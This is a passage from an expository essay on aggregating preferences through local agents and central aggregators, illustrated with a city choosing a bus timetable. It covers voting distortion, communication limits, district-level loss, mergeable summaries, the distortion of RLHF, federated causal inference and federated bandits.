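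A centre that uses chance can do much better. Picking a timetable entirely at random already gives a distortion of at most $m$, because the average timetable has a total utility of $n/m$. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) gives a rule whose distortion grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, which matches a limit that other researchers had already proved. The rule uses representative committees of options, chosen so that as many people as possible have something they rank highly. Fairness to groups helps total utility here, because a rule that neglects a large group's favourites can lose a lot of utility when that group cares strongly and everyone else is indifferent. The paper also gives a different rule, designed for fairness itself, that comes within a factor proportional to $\log m$ of a standard that protects each group according to its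 size.

Few cities would choose a timetable at random, though. Kempe (2019), in *Communication, Distortion, and Randomness in Metric Voting*, notes that even university departments whose members understand randomness rarely use it to make decisions, except to break ties. But if the centre is dividing a budget among bus routes, it can treat a randomised rule's probabilities as shares of the budget instead of picking one route at random.

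The guarantees are much better if preferences behave like distances. In this model, each rider and each timetable has a place in some space, and a rider's cost is the distance to the chosen timetable. For the time of the last bus, the space could be a line, with each rider placed at their ideal time. Distortion is then the chosen option's total cost divided by the lowest possible total. The best deterministic rule has a distortion of exactly 3, however many options there are. For rules that use chance, Chen, Cheng and Wang (2026), in *Tree Plurality Veto*, report that the best possible distortion is between 2.1126 and 2.1372.

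Representing preferences as distances is a strong assumption, however. If the nurse is close to both an early timetable and a late one, the two timetables must be close to each other, so a student who is close to the early one must be fairly close to the late one too. But the nurse might like both because they fit her alternating shifts, while the student has no use for a late bus.

### Adding one person's utility to another's

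The results without distances assume instead that everyone's utilities add up to the same total. *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues) compares this to "one voter, one vote", since it stops anyone from outweighing others by claiming enormous utilities. But it also erases real differences in how much people have at stake. A nurse who might lose her job over the timetable and a shopper who might have a slightly longer walk each get one unit of utility to divide among the options.

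A more basic objection is that utilities may not be comparable between people. Someone's choices can show that they prefer B to A, and perhaps how strongly compared with their other preferences, but there is no common unit for comparing their gain with a neighbour's loss. The bus example depends on such a unit. B is the better choice only if a unit of utility for someone in the smaller group counts for at least 23% as much as a unit for someone in the larger group. Below 23%, A is better, and data about the riders' choices cannot show which weight is right.

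Kempe notes that distortion avoids part of this problem. A rule with low distortion does well under every set of utilities that fits the rankings, so the centre doesn't have to know which set is real, or whether people could state their own utilities. Ebadian and colleagues' rule also keeps its $\sqrt{m}$ guarantee if each person's utilities run from 0 to 1 instead of summing to 1. But both versions fix how much each person counts. That seems defensible for a bus timetable, where giving everyone equal weight is a familiar political choice, but the city should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to whoever writes the software.

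### More useful information in fewer bits

If rankings lose so much, the agents could send approximate utilities instead. Kempe observes that people may be unable to put numbers on their preferences, but software agents voting on mostly economic matters could plausibly calculate approximate utilities. A local agent that has estimated how much each timetable would help or hurt the person it represents already has such numbers.

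Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues devised a way to report utilities using little data. Each person names their few best options and places each one in a broad band of utility. The centre treats each utility as the upper limit of its band, adds up the values for each option and chooses the option with the highest total. With 16 timetables, five bands would be enough, with upper limits of 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. Any utility above the lowest band is then overestimated by a factor of four at most, and errors in the lowest band are too small to matter much. The following table compares this method with other kinds of report for a centre that does not choose randomly.

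| What each agent sends about 16 timetables | Bits per person | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| The favourite | 4 | at most 256-fold |
| A full ranking | about 44 | at least 56-fold |
| A band for every timetable | about 37 | at most 4.3-fold |

Rough ratings are shorter than rankings and give a far better guarantee. A ranking records the exact order of options, even when they are nearly equal, but not the size of the gaps between them. If each agent names a favourite and uses one extra bit to report whether its person values it highly or only moderately, the worst case grows as $m\sqrt{m}$ in the number of options $m$, instead of $m^2$ with the favourite alone.

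Mandal, Shah and Woodruff's *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* later established how far such messages can be shortened. To guarantee a distortion of $d$, each person must send roughly $m/d$ bits if the centre chooses its question in advance. If it draws the question at random and asks everyone the same one, roughly $m/d^3$ bits are enough. Halving the distortion therefore doubles the message length in the first case and multiplies it by eight in the second. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so they show roughly how message length grows but don't give an exact size.

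Both results assume that people's utilities fully determine their answers. An agent could do better by answering at random in the right proportions. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, recall an earlier idea in which each person votes for one option with a probability equal to their utility for it. Someone who values A at 0.6 and B at 0.4 votes for A 60% of the time. In the bus example, A would then get 192 votes on average and B would get 408, which are exactly their total utilities. Chance would typically move these counts by only about nine votes. People would find it strange to vote this way, but software could do it easily. The method depends on agents following the instruction even when misreporting, by casting a vote with certainty, would serve their person better.

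Short messages can also increase distortion when preferences are modelled as distances. Kempe proved that if everyone sends $b$ bits about their ranking in a single round and the centre chooses without randomness, the distortion is at least $(2m-4)/b - 1$. For reports that name only a favourite, he proved a stronger bound of $2m-1$. With 100 timetables, that is at least 199, compared with 3 for the best rule that uses full rankings. Repeated exchanges, including those that use prices as messages, can get more information from short answers.

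Chen and colleagues show that the total number of bits has a limit even when the centre can ask unlimited questions. Suppose a deterministic procedure guarantees a distortion of $\alpha$, and riders must choose between timetables $w$ and $o$. The proof follows the procedure while leaving each rider's preference undecided for as long as possible.

1. In each round, take every rider whose preference is still undecided, and compare the message they would send if they preferred $w$ with the message they would send if they preferred $o$.
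2. If the two messages are the same, leave the preference undecided. If they differ, at least one of them contains something, so give the rider a preference that produces a non-empty message.
3. At the end, let $S$ be the number of riders whose preferences are fixed. Each has sent at least one bit, so the procedure has used at least $S$ bits.
4. Suppose the procedure chooses $w$. It would have chosen $w$ whatever the undecided riders preferred, because their messages would have been the same. So let them all prefer $o$.

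Now put the timetables on a line, with $w$ at −1 and $o$ at 1. Place the undecided riders exactly at $o$ and the others almost at 0, just on the side they prefer. The total distance to $o$ is about $S$, and the total distance to $w$ is about $2(n-S)+S$, or $2n-S$. Since the procedure guarantees a distortion of $\alpha$,

$$\frac{2n-S}{S} \le \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad S \ge \frac{2n}{\alpha+1}.$$

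To achieve the best possible guarantee, 3, the procedure needs at least $n/2$ bits, which is 500,000 in a city of a million riders. The centre can't question only a small group, however cleverly, because everyone else might want the other timetable.

This argument doesn't apply to procedures that use chance. Picking one rider at random and running that person's favourite timetable has an expected distortion just under 3, even though only one agent has to report. That guarantee is for the average over many draws, so a city that picked a rider with unusual preferences could still get a timetable that suits most riders badly.

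### When each district sends only its winner

If the bus example had a third district, where all 300 residents valued A at 0 and B at 1, then 580 of the city's 900 residents would prefer B, and even a simple count of votes would choose it. But if each district's aggregator forwarded only the local winner, A would win two districts to one and the centre would choose A, which has a total utility of 192, compared with 708 for B.

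The first two districts had already lost information about how strongly people held their preferences. The aggregators then discarded the margins, so a narrow win in district 1 counted as much as a unanimous vote in district 3. With two options, a single citywide vote has a worst-case distortion of 3. Three equal districts raise it to 5, and a very large number of districts raises it to almost 7, since an option can win with the support of barely half the people in barely half the districts. If the districts were grouped into regions that also forwarded only their winners, it would rise to about 15, and each further layer would roughly double it again.

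The centre can choose badly even when the aggregators know everyone's exact utilities. Suppose ten equal districts each have a timetable designed around their own school. Residents value their own school's timetable at just over 0.5, a shared crosstown timetable at just under 0.5, and the other schools' timetables at zero. Each aggregator correctly reports its district's favourite, so the centre receives ten different school timetables. The crosstown timetable is not among them, although it would give almost ten times the total utility of any of the ten.

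Filos-Ratsikas, Micha and Voudouris (2019), in *The distortion of distributed voting*, calculated the exact worst-case distortion when $k$ equal-sized districts each pick one of $m$ options and the option with the most local wins is chosen. The distortion is $1 + mk/2$ if each district picks the option with the highest local utility, and $1 + 3m^2k/4$ if it picks the option with the most first places. For 16 timetables and ten districts, these come to 81 and 1,921. Distortion can be even higher when the districts differ in size. The centre cannot recover the information lost in the districts, and Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris (2023), in *Revisiting the Distortion of Distributed Voting*, proved that no deterministic way of combining the local winners would substantially improve these guarantees.

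A city cannot always fix this by redrawing its districts either. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues constructed cases in which the best option loses under every division into equal districts, even when each district uses exact utilities. When a good division exists, finding it can be computationally intractable.

With real preferences, the loss is usually much smaller than the theoretical worst case. Both studies used Jester, a collection of joke ratings from about 70,000 people. Each of the 1,000 runs took 100 people who had rated the same eight jokes, rescaled each person's ratings to sum to 1, and divided the people into districts at random. In the 2023 study, choosing the joke with the most first places gave an average ratio of 1.049 without districts and 1.067 with 25 of them. The Borda count's ratio rose from 1.007 to 1.031. It was the best of the rules that used rankings, although its theoretical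 distortion is unlimited. The randomised rules did worse than most of the simple ones, with ratios between 1.13 and 1.17.

The 2019 study also tried 100 random divisions of each group of people and kept the worst. The average ratio then rose to between about 4.5 and 5.5, even with only two districts and exact utilities. Real neighbourhoods probably fall between a typical random division and the worst one. A random district resembles the whole population, whereas people in a real one share a hospital, a school or a railway station, and so tend to want the same buses. Jokes are also a mild test, because the choice of joke affects hardly anyone's working life.

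The damage grows more slowly if people can vote again at each layer. In Chen and colleagues' method, everyone first names a favourite, and those with the same favourite form a group. The groups then merge in stages. At each stage, everyone in the merging groups ranks the winners from the stage below, and a rule called Plurality Veto picks one. Each option starts with a point for every person who ranks it first. Voters take turns removing a point from the option they like least among those with points left, and the last option to run out wins. If preferences are treated as distances, one stage gives a distortion of at most 3, and each further stage adds at most 2. For rules that lack a particular mathematical property of Plurality Veto, the best bound Chen and colleagues could prove multiplies with each stage. The slower growth requires every agent to answer a new question at every layer.

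### Summaries that can be merged

When the aggregators can forward numbers, a simpler remedy is to send totals. Had the three districts sent vote counts instead of winners, the centre would have added 320 votes for A and 580 for B and chosen B. Had they sent total utilities, the sums would have been 192 for A and 708 for B. Addition gives the same answer however the numbers are grouped, so the centre gets the same totals through any number of layers as it would by adding every individual report itself.

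The median of a whole group can't always be calculated from the medians of its subgroups. Suppose three districts have three riders each, and every rider asks for the last bus to run at either 9 p.m. or midnight. In two of the districts, two riders want 9 p.m. and one wants midnight. In the third, all three want midnight. The district medians are 9 p.m., 9 p.m. and midnight, so the median of the medians is 9 p.m. But five of the nine riders asked for midnight, so the true median is midnight.

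Computer scientists call a summary mergeable if the summary of two groups can be computed from the summaries of each, with no further loss. In symbols, there must be a way of combining summaries, $M$, such that

$$s(G \cup H) = M\big(s(G),\, s(H)\big)$$

for any two separate groups of people $G$ and $H$. For a count or a total, $M$ is addition. An average on its own isn't mergeable, because the centre can't tell whether it came from ten people or ten thousand, but an average sent with its head count is.

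A histogram, which counts how many reports fall into each of several ranges, avoids the trouble with medians. Each aggregator counts how many riders want the last bus in each quarter of an hour, and the layer above adds the counts for each range. From the combined histogram, the centre can find the quarter of an hour that contains the median. It doesn't learn the exact minute, but the error is never more than 15 minutes, however many layers the reports pass through. A mergeable summary can therefore be approximate, as long as merging doesn't add to the error.

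How the aggregators merge rankings determines which voting rules the centre can use. For 16 timetables, adding up first places or Borda points takes 16 numbers either way. A table of how many people prefer each timetable to each other one needs a count for each of 120 pairs, plus the number of people. From that table the centre could calculate the Borda count or apply the Schulze method, which Habermolt uses. Some rules need complete rankings, so the aggregators have to pass on much more data.

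Even a district that names a single winner can avoid adding to the loss if it chooses the winner at random. Filos-Ratsikas and Voudouris analysed a scheme in which each district draws a resident at random, then picks that person's first, second or later choice with fixed probabilities. The centre draws a district with probability proportional to its population and adopts its pick. Every option then has exactly the same chance of winning as if the centre had drawn a resident from the whole city, because an option's citywide chance is the average of its chances in the districts, weighted by population. In the Jester experiments, the results of such rules hardly changed as the number of districts increased.

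Merging summaries preserves their faults as well as their contents. In the original two districts, adding up the votes gives exactly 320 to 280 through any number of layers, and A still wins. An exact total can also hide who bears the losses. Suppose 50 riders lose their morning bus and 50 lose their evening bus. Two separate counts can't show whether 100 people have the small problem of losing one bus or 50 have the serious problem of losing both. The agents would have to count the riders who lose both from the start, since no later step could recover that number. Model updates can be added up in the same way as votes, and updates from people who want opposite things can cancel out.

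### Pooling choices to train one model

Developers of language models face a version of the same problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training chatbots, many people compare pairs of responses. The developer fits a single reward model to all the comparisons, then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. The pooled comparisons summarise what everyone wants, and Gölz and colleagues calculated how much utility is lost by relying on that summary.

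They assume that a person with utilities between 0 and 1 chooses option $x$ over option $y$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(\beta\,(u(x)-u(y))\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the same function that Nam and colleagues' reward model uses, and $\beta$ measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. When $\beta$ is 5, someone who values $x$ at 1 and $y$ at 0 picks $x$ more than 99% of the time. If the gap is only 0.2, they pick it about 73% of the time. People's inconsistency is useful here, because it gives the developer a clue about how strongly they feel.

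The clue is imperfect because the probability can't exceed 100%, however much someone cares. Suppose 9 out of 100 riders need timetable A, valuing it at 1 and every other timetable at 0. The other 91 value A at 0 and every other timetable at 0.04. With $\beta$ at 5, A wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other timetable. The pooled results therefore don't distinguish A from the rest, although its average utility is about 2.5 times as high.

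Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

when there are many options, even with unlimited data. The formula gives about 2.5 when $\beta$ is 5, and approaches $\beta/2$ as $\beta$ grows. Unlike the guarantees for rankings, it doesn't get worse as the number of options increases.

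Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. It looks for a mixture of responses that does at least as well as any permitted alternative in head-to-head comparisons, averaged over the people who choose. RLHF has a worse guarantee. When the developer lets the model change freely, RLHF's distortion is at least about $\beta$ for large $\beta$, twice the limit, and at most on the order of $\beta^2$. In practice, developers restrict how far training can move a model from its starting behaviour, and RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with $\beta$. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative that skips the separate reward model, has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis.

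For example, suppose most people love timetable C, like A slightly and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority wants only B. Most of the comparisons involve C, which usually wins. The minority's votes can let B beat C slightly more often than A does, so the reward model scores B above A. This does no harm if the city can run C, but if it doesn't have enough drivers for C, the centre will choose B, although A would be much better for people on average. Nash learning avoids this mistake because it compares the permitted options with one another.

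The results for RLHF also depend on a connection with the Borda count, a points-based voting rule. Gölz and colleagues credit Siththaranjan and colleagues with observing in 2023 that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks options in the same order as their Borda scores. In this setting, an option's Borda score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. If nothing limits how far training can move the model, RLHF therefore chooses the Borda winner, whether or not the developer meant to use that rule.

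In the earlier example with four timetables, this procedure would choose C, everyone's second choice. If every pair comes up equally often and people always choose according to their rankings, C wins two thirds of its comparisons, while A and B each win half. C is a good compromise if people like it nearly as much as their favourite, but not if they can't use it. The score also depends on which comparisons people make. C's lead would shrink if most of its comparisons were against A and B and few against D. Gölz and colleagues raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models that relies on this kind of calculation and shows new and highly ranked models more often than others.

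These are theoretical worst cases, so they don't measure how much today's chatbots lose, but they do suggest a reason to give each person a local agent. The loss arises because pooling mixes choices from people who want different things. An agent that had seen its own person make many comparisons could first estimate that person's utilities, up to a constant that doesn't affect which option has the highest total. The centre could then add up these estimates and, in principle, find the best option without distortion. This would still assume that $\beta$ is the same for everyone. If the nurse chooses carefully and the student carelessly, the nurse will appear to have stronger preferences, even if the timetable matters just as much to both of them.

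## How can the centre learn what its actions do from summaries alone?

If the city adds buses in April and average satisfaction rises from 5 to 6 by June, the extra buses may have helped, or people may find waiting easier in warm weather. The reports can also make helpful buses look harmful. If a city sends extra buses to the districts with the most complaints, those districts may still be less satisfied than the rest. Better agents or pooled raw data wouldn't solve this, because the centre would still need a fair comparison of satisfaction with and without the extra buses.

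Ideally it would know how each rider would rate both timetables over the same days. Let $Y_i(1)$ be rider $i$'s rating under the new timetable and $Y_i(0)$ the rating under the old one. The average treatment effect is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\big[Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)\big]$$

Nobody can observe both ratings for the same rider. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on Federated Causal Discovery and Inference* that researchers therefore generally can't determine effects on individuals, and estimate the average effect instead. Random assignment makes this possible. If a coin toss decides who gets the new timetable, both groups have the same weather and differ only by chance in how readily they complain, so the difference between their average ratings is an unbiased estimate of $\tau$.

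Random assignment also cancels out errors that the agents make equally under both timetables. If agents that run on the same language model all overstate satisfaction by a point, both groups' averages rise by a point and the difference between them stays the same. The comparison is still biased if the size of the error depends on the timetable. For example, agents that notice missed connections but not crowding would overrate a timetable with punctual but packed buses.

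### Varying an action that everyone shares

Everyone at a stop gets the same bus, so the city can randomise timetables by route, district or week, but not by rider. This leaves far fewer independent comparisons than there are riders. A thousand people on one route share its roadworks and drivers, so the city learns less from their ratings than from those of a thousand people on different routes. Alternating timetables from week to week is also difficult because riders take time to learn a timetable and carry over habits from the week before.

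Methods for estimating effects also usually assume that effects don't spill over from one group to another. *Federated Causal Inference* (Khellaf, Bellet and Josse, 2025) lists this among its conditions under the standard name, the stable unit treatment value assumption. A bus trial could easily break it. If the extra buses for the trial routes come from the unchanged routes, satisfaction might rise by one point on the trial routes and fall by one point on the others. The centre would see a difference of two points and conclude that the new timetable is a great success, even though riders are no better off on average if the two groups are equally large. The city also couldn't extend the trial to every route, because it would have nowhere to take the buses from. Randomising whole districts that share few buses and riders would reduce the spillover but leave even fewer units to compare.

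### Three numbers for each group

Once the city has run a fair trial, the centre needs surprisingly little information to estimate the average effect. For each group, it needs the number of riders $n$, the sum of their ratings $S$ and the sum of the squared ratings $Q$. From these it can calculate the mean and the variance, which measures how widely the ratings spread:

$$\bar y = \frac{S}{n}, \qquad v = \frac{Q}{n} - \bar y^{\,2}$$

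The estimated effect is the difference between the two means, $\bar y_1 - \bar y_0$. If riders' ratings are independent, its standard error is about $\sqrt{v_1/n_1 + v_0/n_0}$, and the true effect probably lies within two standard errors of the estimate. The individual ratings would add nothing to this calculation. Statisticians call a summary sufficient when it keeps all the information in the raw data that is relevant to a stated question under a stated model. All three numbers are also mergeable, so they can pass through any number of aggregators intact.

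Suppose 600 riders on unchanged routes all rate the service 5. On the trial routes, 300 riders raise their rating to 8 and 300 lower theirs to 2.

| Routes | Riders | Sum | Sum of squares | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 600 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Trial | 600 | 3,000 | 20,400 | 5 | 9 |

The estimated effect is zero, plus or minus about 0.24. The new timetable changed every rider's rating by three points, and the variances show that riders disagree about it, but a centre that looked only at the means would conclude that it makes no difference.

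The margin of 0.24 may be much too narrow, because the city randomised routes, not riders. If there are 20 trial routes with 30 riders each, and everyone on ten of them gives an 8 while everyone on the other ten gives a 2, the city effectively has 20 independent observations, not 600, and the margin is about 1.4. The centre can calculate this only if it receives separate totals for each route, which it won't if an aggregator adds the routes together first.

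Even with the variance, the centre can't tell who is harmed. The 300 unhappy riders could be night workers, students or a random mixture. The variance is this informative only because riders on the unchanged routes all agreed. If they had also split evenly between 8s and 2s, the two groups' figures would be identical. Those figures would fit both a timetable that affected nobody and one that turned every 8 into a 2 and every 2 into an 8.

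To find out whether night workers bear the losses, the city has to ask agents to keep separate totals for them before the ratings arrive, because it can't split a combined total afterwards. Choosing subgroups in advance is good practice anyway, since someone who searches 20 subgroups afterwards will find, on average, one "effect" that is due to chance at the usual 5% threshold. But the city can't track every subgroup that might matter, because small ones give uncertain estimates and make individuals easier to identify. It would be sensible to start with people who could lose most from a bad timetable, such as those with no other way to reach work.

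### Why district averages can mislead

Comparing districts may not solve this, because the averages can mislead the centre about which group is happier. Suppose night workers make up 20% of riders in one district and 60% in another, and average satisfaction with the timetable is 6.2 in the first and 5.0 in the second. The second average could be lower because night workers dislike the timetable. But night workers could also be the happier group in both districts. The averages would be the same if they rated the timetable 7 in both, while everyone else rated it 6 in the first and 2 in the second, perhaps because the second district had cut daytime buses to pay for night ones.

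Inferring a relation between individuals from figures about groups is called the ecological fallacy. Khellaf and colleagues mention it as one of the traps in combining studies. Adding more districts won't necessarily remove it, because whatever made daytime riders unhappy may be common wherever there are many night workers. One extra sum per district would remove it. Each agent multiplies its rider's rating by 1 if the rider works nights and by 0 otherwise, and the aggregator adds the results. Dividing the total by the number of night workers gives their average rating. The agent has to do the multiplication before the rider's rating and work schedule are separated.

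### Matrices that reproduce the pooled answer

Linear regression extends this idea to many facts at once. Picture a table $X$ with a row for each rider and a column for each fact, and a list $y$ of the riders' ratings. Regression finds the weight for each column that best predicts the ratings. Doing so doesn't require the table itself. It is enough to have $X^\top X$, which contains the sum of the products of every pair of columns, and $X^\top y$, which contains the sum of each column multiplied by the ratings. The weights are

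$$\hat\beta = (X^\top X)^{-1} X^\top y$$

In the trial with 1,200 riders, suppose half of each group work nights and that these are the riders whose ratings fell to 2. Use four columns: a 1 for everybody, a 1 for riders on trial routes, a 1 for night workers, and a 1 for night workers on trial routes. The centre receives

$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}1200&600&600&300\\600&600&300&300\\600&300&600&300\\300&300&300&300\end{pmatrix}, \qquad X^\top y=\begin{pmatrix}6000\\3000\\2100\\600\end{pmatrix}$$

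and calculates weights of 5, 3, 0 and −6. The baseline rating is 5, the trial adds 3 for people who don't work nights, night workers don't differ on unchanged routes, and the trial costs them 6 points relative to everyone else, a net loss of 3. With the sum of squared ratings as well, the centre can calculate the standard errors.

Each entry is a sum over riders, so adding up the agents' contributions gives exactly the same matrices and weights as pooling the data. Khellaf and colleagues prove a version of this for medical studies. If every study sends its own regression weights and its matrix, a suitable weighted average equals the pooled result, provided each study has enough participants to fit its own regression. One rider's agent never has enough data to do that, but if agents send their parts of $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$ instead of finished weights, the centre only has to invert the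 total. One rider's part reveals that rider's facts, so the agents would need a way to add their reports without showing them to anyone. The matrices also grow quickly, and with 100 columns $X^\top X$ contains 5,050 different numbers.

This exactness has limits. The summaries lose any fact that has no column and any combination of facts that nobody thought to multiply. Predicting a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a rider complains, usually requires logistic regression, which generally has to reread every rider's facts each time it adjusts its weights. No fixed set of sums can replace those facts unless there are few enough combinations of them to count each one.

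The exact pooled answer can also be wrong. Suppose average satisfaction is 7 in one district and 4 in a second district of equal size, and the new timetable has no effect. If 90% of riders in the first district and 10% in the second are on trial routes, trial riders average 6.7 and the others 4.3. Pooling the ratings, or adding up their totals, then shows a false benefit of 2.4 points. A column for each district would correct this, but the agents have to include it from the start.

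### One round of messages or many

Khellaf and colleagues compare three ways for separate sites to estimate a common effect. In meta-analysis, each site estimates the effect and a server averages the estimates. In a one-shot method, each site sends its regression weights to the server, which combines them and sends the result back. Each site then uses the combined weights to calculate its effect for a final average. In a gradient-based method, sites improve one shared regression over many rounds, as in federated learning, and then calculate the effects.

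For sites that study similar people, they derive how precise each method is with large samples. Let $n$ be the total number of participants, $\rho_k$ the share of them at site $k$, $p_k$ the share of that site's participants who get the treatment, and $p$ the share who get it overall. The variances of meta-analysis weighted by site size and of the pooled estimate are

$$V_{\text{meta}} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\sigma^2\sum_k \frac{\rho_k}{p_k(1-p_k)} + g\Big), \qquad V_{\text{pool}} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{p(1-p)} + g\Big)$$

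where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the outcomes and $g$ measures how much the effect varies between people. The one-shot and gradient-based methods both match the pooled variance. In one of their simulations, five equal sites treated 90%, 90%, 90%, 10% and 10% of participants. The sum in the first formula is then 11.1, while $1/(p(1-p))$ is only 4.1, so meta-analysis makes the noise term 2.7 times as large.

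The difference arises because a site that treats nearly everyone has few untreated people to compare them with. Pooling also compares them with untreated people from other sites, which is valid only if the sites don't otherwise differ. If the sites have different baselines, meta-analysis remains unbiased but the other methods need adjusting. In the simulations with small, varied sites, meta-analysis weighted by size was nearly as precise as adjusted pooling. This makes sense because, when each site has its own baseline, most of the information comes from comparisons within sites.

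Khellaf and colleagues also tested the methods on records of 8,097 brain-injury patients at 13 sites. They kept the patients' real characteristics but simulated the treatment and its outcomes, so they knew the true effect. It was 0.37 in the linear version and about 1.07 in the nonlinear one. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square error) over repeated samples.

| Method | Rounds | Error, linear outcomes | Error, nonlinear outcomes |
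|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis, weighted by size | 1 | 1.238 | 1.923 |
| Meta-analysis, weighted by precision | 1 | 0.116 | 0.136 |
| One-shot, weighted by size | 2 | 1.161 | 1.064 |
| One-shot, weighted by matrices | 2 | 0.117 | 0.120 |
| Gradient-based | many | 0.073 | 0.078 |
| Pooled data | none | 0.073 | 0.078 |

Both methods that weight sites by size performed very badly, with errors about three times the true effect in the linear version. Some sites were tiny, and a regression on a handful of patients can give wildly inaccurate estimates. Precision weights fix this by giving less weight to unreliable sites, but they cause bias when sites have different populations, because the average no longer reflects the number of people at each site. The one-shot method with matrices should in theory have matched the pooled result. Numerical problems at the smallest sites may explain its larger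 error.

For a city with district aggregators, the most useful result may be that all these methods are equally precise in large samples if the same fraction of people get the treatment at every site. Khellaf and colleagues recommend meta-analysis in that case because it takes one message. Unlike a hospital researcher, who usually has to accept existing trials, a city designs its own. It could avoid most of the mathematics by putting half the riders in every district on trial routes.

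### Borrowing from people who may be different

An earlier bus may help one district but harm another. Guo and colleagues call such differences in cause and effect a defining challenge of the field because they can invalidate both simple pooling and meta-analysis. Several recent methods therefore estimate the effect in one target group and borrow from other groups only as far as they are informative.

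Li and Duan (2024), in *Efficient collaborative learning of the average treatment effect under data sharing constraints*, use two rounds of summaries to estimate a treatment's average effect at a target site. The other sites first send summaries of their participants, treatments and outcomes. The target site compares these with its own records, estimates how each site differs and sends the result to all of them. Each site uses this to calculate a second set of summaries, which the target combines. Under the method's assumptions, adding a site never makes a large-sample estimate worse than using the target's data alone. In simulations with four sites of 2,000 people, the method stayed accurate whether or not the sites were alike. Treating all the sites as alike gave the most precise estimate when they were, but a biased one when they weren't.

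The guarantee depends on choosing a mathematical form for the differences between sites. A very flexible form is safer but loses some precision. The method also needs individual records at the target site, which the centre in this architecture doesn't have. A district aggregator could hold those records if its residents trusted it with their data.

*Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Causal Inference Leveraging Effect-Measure Transportability* (Cao and Yang, 2025) distinguishes two assumptions about what carries over between sites. The stricter one is that similar people have the same average outcomes everywhere, both with and without the treatment. The weaker one is only that the treatment has the same average effect on similar people everywhere. For example, similar people in two districts could start with average scores of 4 and 6, and both groups could gain a point from an earlier bus. The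 stricter assumption gives more precise estimates when it holds, but it holds less often.

Whether an effect carries over from one site to another can depend on how the centre measures it. If a new timetable cuts missed connections from 10% to 5% in one district and from 20% to 10% in another, it halves them in both, but the reduction in percentage points is twice as large in the second. Cao and Yang's method first gives every site a weight and then uses the weights to select the compatible sites. Weighting alone can leave some influence with sites that should have none, and testing every combination soon becomes impractical as the number of sites grows.

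Nearly all the data in this research come from medicine. Li and Duan's example uses the health records of 2,255 people with diabetes in seven American states, taken from an already centralised collection. A hospital has records of what happened to hundreds or thousands of patients, whereas a local agent has one person and has to infer how satisfied that person is. The statistical results would apply to totals from personal agents if the agents' reports were accurate, but these studies didn't test that.

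### Learning while the buses are running

In a trial of fixed length, many people may be stuck with a bad timetable until the end. The city would rather drop the timetable as soon as the evidence is clear, but not because of one unlucky week. Mathematicians study this trade-off as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. They measure performance by regret, the total payoff lost compared with choosing the best action every time.

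*Federated Multi-Armed Bandits* (Shi and Shen, 2021) adapts the problem to a centre that sees only averages. In the paper's simpler version, a fixed group of clients try the same set of actions, and the best action is the one with the highest average payoff across all clients. *Almost Cost-Free Communication in Federated Best Arm Identification* (2022) points out that this action may not be any client's own favourite. The crosstown timetable is an example. It never reached the centre when districts sent only their favourites, but the centre would find it if they sent an average for every option.

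Shi and Shen's algorithm, Fed1-UCB, works in phases. Every client tries each remaining action equally often, so it suits an action that everyone shares.

1. The city runs each remaining timetable for the same number of days.
2. Each agent sends its rider's average rating for each timetable.
3. The centre averages these over all riders. It also calculates a margin of error, $B = \sqrt{6\sigma^2 \ln T / N}$, where $N$ is the number of ratings each timetable has had so far, $T$ is the total number of days and $\sigma$ describes how noisy the ratings are.
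4. It drops every timetable that trails the leader by at least $2B$, and starts the next phase with the rest.

Suppose 1,000 riders give ratings between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is 0.5, the city plans for 1,000 days, and each timetable runs for one week in each phase. After the first phase, $N$ is 7,000 and $B$ is about 0.038, so the centre drops any timetable that scores at least 0.077 below the best one.

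With high probability, a timetable that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ is gone by the first phase in which $N$ reaches $96\sigma^2 \ln T/\Delta^2$. Each of those ratings represents a loss of $\Delta$, so the regret from that timetable is roughly

$$\frac{96\,\sigma^2 \ln T}{\Delta}$$

The number of riders doesn't appear in this formula. With more riders, the search ends sooner and each bears a smaller share of the same total loss. The agents also need to send few messages. If phase length grows in proportion to $\ln T$, the number of messages needed doesn't increase with $T$. In the bus example, three reports from each agent are enough to eliminate a timetable that is worse by 0.1, but each agent may need to send ten if the timetable is worse by only 0.05.

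The calculation assumes that the noise in one rider's ratings is unrelated to the noise in another's. A snowstorm would lower all 1,000 ratings at once, which could lead the centre to drop a good timetable. Agents also have to keep trying actions that are bad for the people they serve. *Reward Teaching for Federated Multi-armed Bandits* (2023) more realistically assumes that clients pursue their own rewards. If riders can choose between services, the nurse's agent has no reason to book her on a bus she dislikes just to give the city data.

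The riders who take part may also not resemble the rest of the city. Shi and Shen's second algorithm, Fed2-UCB, therefore adds new clients in every phase and widens the margin of error to allow for the unrepresentative sample. They tested both algorithms on film ratings from 2,113 people, with the films sorted into 100 groups. Fed1-UCB failed to find the best group with only 200 people. It found the group when everyone took part from the beginning, but with high regret. Fed2-UCB, which added people gradually, did considerably better.

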